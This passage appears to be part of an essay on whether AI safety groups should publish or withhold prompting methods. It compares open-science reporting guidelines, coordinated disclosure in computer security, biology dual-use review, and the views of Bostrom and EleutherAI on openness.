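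Conjecture's staff faced a smaller version of this problem, since its coordinator had to hear about every secret project and approvals could be slow. The comparison is limited, because a recipe for a pathogen could kill people directly, while a prompt mostly helps somebody use a model better. The complaint itself described online discussion of AI alignment as thriving by contrast. A biosecurity grantmaker replied that much of the silence in biosecurity came from lack of time, delicate relationships with donors and worries about public relations rather than from infohazards, and thought these causes would be easier to fix.

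### When secrecy costs less

A group that sets a risky idea aside can work on something else. If it waits T days and the other work is q times as valuable, it loses the equivalent of T(1 − q) days of work on the original idea. With T = 180 and q = 0.9, the loss is 18 days, which may be worth accepting to avoid real harm. The researcher who answered Millidge on LessWrong had this kind of waiting in mind.

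A group that keeps a prompting method secret can still use it privately, so the delay mostly affects other people. If the method would save 5% of the working time of 200 alignment researchers elsewhere, they lose 1,800 days of work when it is kept secret for 180 days (200 × 0.05 × 180). A group that looks only at its own progress will miss this loss. Other researchers can use a good prompt as soon as they read it, whereas MIRI could argue that its early work was of little use to others.

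Written rules can make secrecy less tiring. In its infohazard policy, Conjecture argued that without such rules people have to invent an arrangement for each secret and lose goodwill by insisting on it. It wanted keeping a secret to require "zero social capital", and said that access to secrets was no sign of status, since a junior engineer might know things that a senior one didn't. The policy probably reduces awkwardness, but it does less about status, because staff could still tell colleagues that they worked on secret projects as long as they added nothing more, and that claim is impressive but impossible to check.

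Research circulated privately still gets some criticism, and obscure research may get most of the criticism it would have received in public. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that few people had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Christiano and a handful of others had engaged with it, but most of academia and industry had taken no interest. Open Philanthropy had also arranged an evaluation and then made a large grant. If only five people would ever read a piece of work closely, sharing it privately with those five loses little criticism. Prompting methods have far more potential critics, since anyone with access to the model can try one and report that it fails.

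### What better administration could fix

Some of these costs would remain even if a group ran its secrecy perfectly. Others come from how people run it:

| Cost | Main source | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders can't find mistakes | Secrecy | Confidential review, though by fewer people |
| Other groups can't use the method | Secrecy | Sharing it with chosen groups |
| Other groups repeat failed work | Secrecy | Publishing failures that reveal nothing dangerous |
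| Nobody checks whether an idea is new or works | Administration | Requiring a search and a test soon after the idea becomes secret |
| Staff wait for permission | Administration | Deadlines and a deputy |
| Staff misunderstand what they may share | Administration | Written terms that everyone receives |
| Newcomers can't learn how to judge risks | Both | A manual with worked examples |
| People gain status from claims nobody can check | Both | Later reviews of whether old secrets deserved secrecy |

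Many of the failures that Millidge described are in the administrative rows, so they are reasons to manage secrecy better as much as to abandon it. The MIRI team's confusion over permission also belongs in those rows. The dispute over cognitive emulation does not belong there, because the critics would still have lacked the plan even if Conjecture had followed its rules perfectly.

To measure the delay, a group would need to record, for each secret, when someone had the idea, when the group searched the literature and tested it, when each person asked for access and got an answer, and when somebody outside the project first criticised it. It would also need to record the hours spent on secrecy procedures and why each project ended. Conjecture's access documents already listed who knew each secret, so adding dates would have taken minutes. None of these records would have to describe the method.

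A group could run a small experiment without publishing anything. It could show a randomly chosen half of its secret projects to a trusted outside critic after one month and the rest after six, then compare how soon the group dropped the bad ones. If bad projects reviewed early ended three months sooner on average, the group would know roughly how much time it was losing to late criticism.

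## How withholding compares with open-science expectations

A safety group that reports a result but withholds the prompt behind it also departs from the scientific norm that others should be able to repeat the work. That norm has always had exceptions. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on open science, which says that access to publications, data, software and source code should be as open as possible and that any restriction should be proportionate and justified. Acceptable reasons include national security, privacy and intellectual property. Fear of speeding up AI is not listed, although a government could probably treat it as a matter of national security. Oddly, this makes it easier to defend withholding a prompt by calling it a trade secret than by arguing that publishing it might be dangerous.

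### What authors are supposed to publish

Studies of language models are unusually hard to repeat. Developers update models without changing their names, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that prompt formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It therefore requires researchers to publish all their prompts, the exact model version, its settings and the date of the study.

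Medical researchers have a similar standard for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, developed it after 531 clinicians, editors, patients and others voted on what to include. Authors should provide their prompts and every answer the chatbot gave, state the day and city of each query, and say where readers can find the code.

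Other bodies ask for less. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) asks medical researchers to explain how they designed and selected their prompts, but its checklist has no item for the prompts' wording. A study could satisfy it without publishing any prompts, unless they are in its code. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires "information sufficient for the reproduction of results", but this can be a description of the code rather than the code itself. Even for papers in its reproducibility track, NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it.

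Reviewers for IJCAI, another large AI conference, have a grade for papers that lack code or data but describe their methods clearly enough for an expert to reproduce the main results if given the missing material. They mark a paper as irreproducible if it omits something essential without explaining why. A group that withholds a dataset for safety reasons could get the better grade by saying so. This doesn't help much when the prompt itself is the discovery, because a description that an expert could follow would reveal the prompt.

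Baltes and colleagues also allow exceptions. Researchers who can't disclose a full prompt for reasons such as privacy or confidentiality may give a summary or examples instead. They contrast this with guidelines for research on human-computer interaction, which require authors to disclose a prompt only if it is central to their claims. Researchers presenting a secret prompting method would still have to disclose the prompt under that rule, because their claims are about the prompt.

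### What authors actually publish

Many authors don't meet these standards. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers from three leading conferences and found that about 70% gave the wording of their prompts, but only 16% gave the exact model version. It also analysed survey answers from 89 people who review for those conferences, of whom 69% considered the exact prompts essential and 82% the exact model version.

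The share of medical studies that report full prompts varies widely. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 papers and found full prompts in 68%. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, found full prompts in 41% of 246 radiology studies and no prompts in 26%. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* found full prompts in 13 of 38 studies (34%) of chatbots that help patients with heart disease and diabetes.

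Hardly any of these researchers were worried about speeding up AI. Korn and colleagues suspect that prompts go unreported partly because of page limits and a habit of treating prompt wording as a minor technical detail. A safety group that withheld a prompt would therefore look much like a careless radiology team unless it said the omission was deliberate.

New guidelines don't seem to change habits quickly. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies from before and after July 2024, when the TRIPOD-LLM checklist first appeared online, and found that the share with full prompts had fallen from 52% to 30%. The checklist probably didn't cause the fall, because it didn't call for the wording of prompts and the later group covers only about five months, so many of those studies must have been finished before the checklist was available.

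Publishing the prompt does not guarantee that others can reproduce the result. Baltes and colleagues describe a check of 85 software engineering papers from 2024, of which 18 used OpenAI models and came with shared materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Publishing the prompt therefore falls short of open-science expectations, but it gives readers a much better chance of checking the result than they would have without it.

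### A result that nobody can check

Suppose a group reports that a secret prompt raises a model's score on 100 questions from 50 to 80. An outsider tries a few prompts and never gets above 55. This is no evidence against the reported result, because the group can reply that the outsider used the wrong prompt. The outsider also cannot find out whether the secret prompt contains a better way of reasoning or some worked examples that closely resemble the test questions.

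An outsider who had the prompt could read it for hints and then run it on 100 new questions of the same kind. If the method really gets 80% right, its scores on two such sets will rarely differ by more than about 11 points, so a score of 60% would be good evidence that the group had exaggerated.

The outsider also needs to know how many prompts the group tried. If it tested 20 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt had a true accuracy of 50% with independent random variation, the best would get about 59 right. The group could publish that prompt in full and still mislead readers about how well it works. Authors are much worse at reporting how many prompts they tried than at reporting the prompts themselves. In the review of 137 health chatbot studies, 136 didn't describe any prompt testing stage.

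A group can offer a weaker check without revealing its prompt. An outsider writes 100 new questions, and the group runs them and sends back the model's answers. A score near 80 would rule out luck and copied hints. It would not show why the prompt works or prove that the group used the model it named, and a determined cheat could answer the questions by hand. Still, the check takes little effort and would make a secret result from a group with a decent reputation more believable, so it is surprising that it isn't standard practice.

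### EleutherAI's case for openness, and its limits

EleutherAI had two main reasons for working openly. The first was that secrecy would achieve little. Leahy argued in 2021 that once OpenAI had shown what GPT-3 could do, anyone with enough money could build something similar, so keeping a copy private would not stop the companies people were worried about. The second was that safety researchers outside those companies needed large models whose internals they could study. EleutherAI's members also valued doing research in public because people without an academic post could join in.

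Both reasons carry over to simple prompting methods, which other people will probably find soon and alignment researchers can use at once.

But Leahy's argument was about copying something that others already had. EleutherAI would not have released a model larger or more capable than any in existence. A group that discovers a really new prompting method is in the position EleutherAI made an exception for. EleutherAI's argument for openness is therefore strongest for methods that are already partly known, where the decision whether to publish matters least.

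### Bostrom's more conditional view

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), thought that nearly any kind of openness was good in the near term, because more people could use what already existed. He worried about the last stages of a race to build superintelligent AI. Suppose a developer needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. With a year's lead, it can take that time and still finish first. If every rival has the same algorithms, one of them may go ahead without the controls. A close race also discourages developers from adopting any safety measure that slows the system down.

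He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided that it did not reveal too much else, and he also welcomed openness about goals. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race, while openness about science and code was most likely to help competitors catch up.

Chain of thought doesn't fit this scheme well because it is both a safety technique and a capability advance. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty with alignment techniques, which it counts both as ways of reducing risk and as part of what a model can do. Bostrom's proviso about revealing too much else applies to nearly every method that a safety group would find hard to judge.

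His argument about the race is more useful, because it depends on who publishes. If the leading laboratory publishes a prompt that only it knew, its rivals catch up a little. If a small safety group publishes a prompt that nobody knew, the leader and its rivals all get it on the same day, so AI moves faster but the race does not obviously become closer. Bostrom considered a modest overall speed-up much less important than a closer race. By his reasoning, then, a small group has less to fear from publishing than a leading laboratory does. (The exception is a prompt that the leader has already found and kept to itself.)

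Bostrom also argued that if dangerous AI is a long way off, openness now does little harm, because anything published today will have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and close later, although nobody could then rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Prompting methods spread within months or a few years, so the argument favours publishing them unless the critical period is very near. People who take METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration as a sign that it is near would reach the opposite conclusion.

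Bostrom expected outsiders to help more with safety than with capabilities, because developers can easily fool themselves about how safe a system is but can quickly test how capable it is. This supports Millidge's complaint about ideas that outsiders never get to criticise. But Bostrom added that the opposite might be true for an unusually careful and altruistic group, because openness would bring in people who cared less about the public good. Most AI safety groups probably think they are unusually careful, so most could claim this exception.

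### How computer security handles dangerous findings

Security researchers regularly find flaws that would help criminals. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately gives the software's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker confirms it and writes a patch. The finder then publishes an account of the flaw, usually after the patch is out, so that others can protect themselves and learn from the mistake.

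A deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since the 1980s, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker issues a patch in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that people can install it. In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing which product a flaw is in and when the deadline expires, about a week after reporting the flaw and without any technical details. Safety groups could quite easily copy this practice by announcing that they have withheld a method and when they will reconsider.

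In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed extending software vulnerability disclosure to flaws in general-purpose AI, including safety failures that a security team might not count as bugs. They wanted a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports on to other developers, since a flaw in one model often appears in others. NeurIPS now tells authors whose papers expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. The conference sets no deadline, so a slow owner might hold up a paper for a long time, a problem that deadlines solved for ordinary software.

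Ordinary software and language models also differ in what a finder can safely publish. Full details of a software flaw do limited harm once most people have installed the patch, but an input that defeats one model's safeguards may still work on another developer's model. The finder can describe the type of failure, the models tested and the developer's response, and withhold the exact input until the other developers have had time to act. Even that delay may not be enough for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can update the copies people already have.

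### How biology reviews dual-use research

Dual-use research in biology has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. Under rules that the US government introduced in 2012 and 2014, funders and universities reviewed work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease spread more easily. Reviewers could ask for changes to the experiment or to the plan for publishing it. The best-known dispute came earlier, in December 2011, when a government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The methods were to go only to scientists who needed them, but nobody could quickly work out who should qualify or how to send them the details. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published in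 full in mid-2012.

### No patch and nobody to warn

Coordinated disclosure works because the person who hears first can fix the problem. If someone had discovered chain of thought in 2020, the obvious company to tell privately would have been OpenAI, which made GPT-3. But OpenAI would have had no reason to stop GPT-3 from doing arithmetic correctly, and would naturally have responded by training its next model to write out its steps. The warning would have given the method to one of the organisations most able to exploit it.

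A disclosure deadline also loses its purpose when a group withholds a prompting method. After a software patch comes out, more people install it each week, so publishing the flaw does less harm. With a prompting method, the harm from publishing shrinks only as other people get closer to finding the method themselves.

Coordinated disclosure does fit one important case, when a new prompt reveals that a model can do something dangerous that its developer's tests missed. The developer can then repeat its tests with the better prompt, restrict access or watch for misuse. The finder could tell the developer first, then publish that the earlier tests were too weak while keeping the prompt private for longer. This procedure addresses a problem with the developer's safety claims, though, and would not slow the spread of the method among people who just want better answers.

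Biology is a closer match, because a recipe for making a virus more contagious can't be patched, and reviewers have to decide before the information gets out. But biology reviewers have a list of pathogens and experiments to work from, and they have power over researchers through grants and laboratory approval, neither of which someone needs to experiment with prompts. A stranger is also much more likely to post the same prompt on a forum during a months-long review than to repeat an experiment that requires a high-security laboratory.

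### Between secrecy and full release

The simplest compromise between publishing a method and hiding it is to delay publication. A delay reduces the benefit to alignment researchers as well as the acceleration of AI capabilities, so it is more useful if a group gives the prompt to some of those researchers on the first day.

Choosing the recipients is the difficult part. Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments should receive information about how developers build their models, while independent experts and other developers should receive only information about risks and ways to reduce them. A developer would have to contribute information to get any. That works for reports of accidents and dangerous abilities. But a group that withholds a prompting method to avoid acceleration least wants to tell other developers, so the recipients would have to be mainly alignment researchers and perhaps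 a government testing body. Kolt and colleagues also expect recipients to keep the information secure, which a loose network of researchers may find hard.

Access on application is fairer to people the group doesn't already know, because anyone can ask and the group judges each request by published criteria, such as the purpose of the work and whether the applicant also does capabilities research. Reviewing requests takes staff time. The bird flu dispute suggests that a group should write the procedure before it has anything to withhold.

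Outside review reveals the least about a method, so it also leaves readers the least to check. Conjecture wanted outsiders to approve the release of its secrets, and METR has reviewed evidence Anthropic removed from public reports. Reviewers can both test a prompting method and advise on when to publish it. They would do both better if the group also let them run the prompt on their own questions.

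The table assumes that nobody leaks the method and that readers have private access to it only if the option provides it.

| Option | What a reader can still verify | What a competitor still learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed release | Nothing at first; after the release date, as much as with any open paper | At first, only what the group announces; later, the whole method |
| Results without prompts | Whether the score holds up, if the group agrees to run fresh questions, but not why | That the gain is possible, how big it is and on which tasks |
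| Named recipients | Whether people with the prompt got the same result, if they publish their findings | That the method exists and, from the list of recipients, roughly what it is for |
| Access on application | Everything, if the group accepts the application; otherwise, only what successful applicants report | That the method exists and what the application page says about it |
| Outside review | Who examined the evidence and what they concluded | The conclusion and any clues in the public summary |
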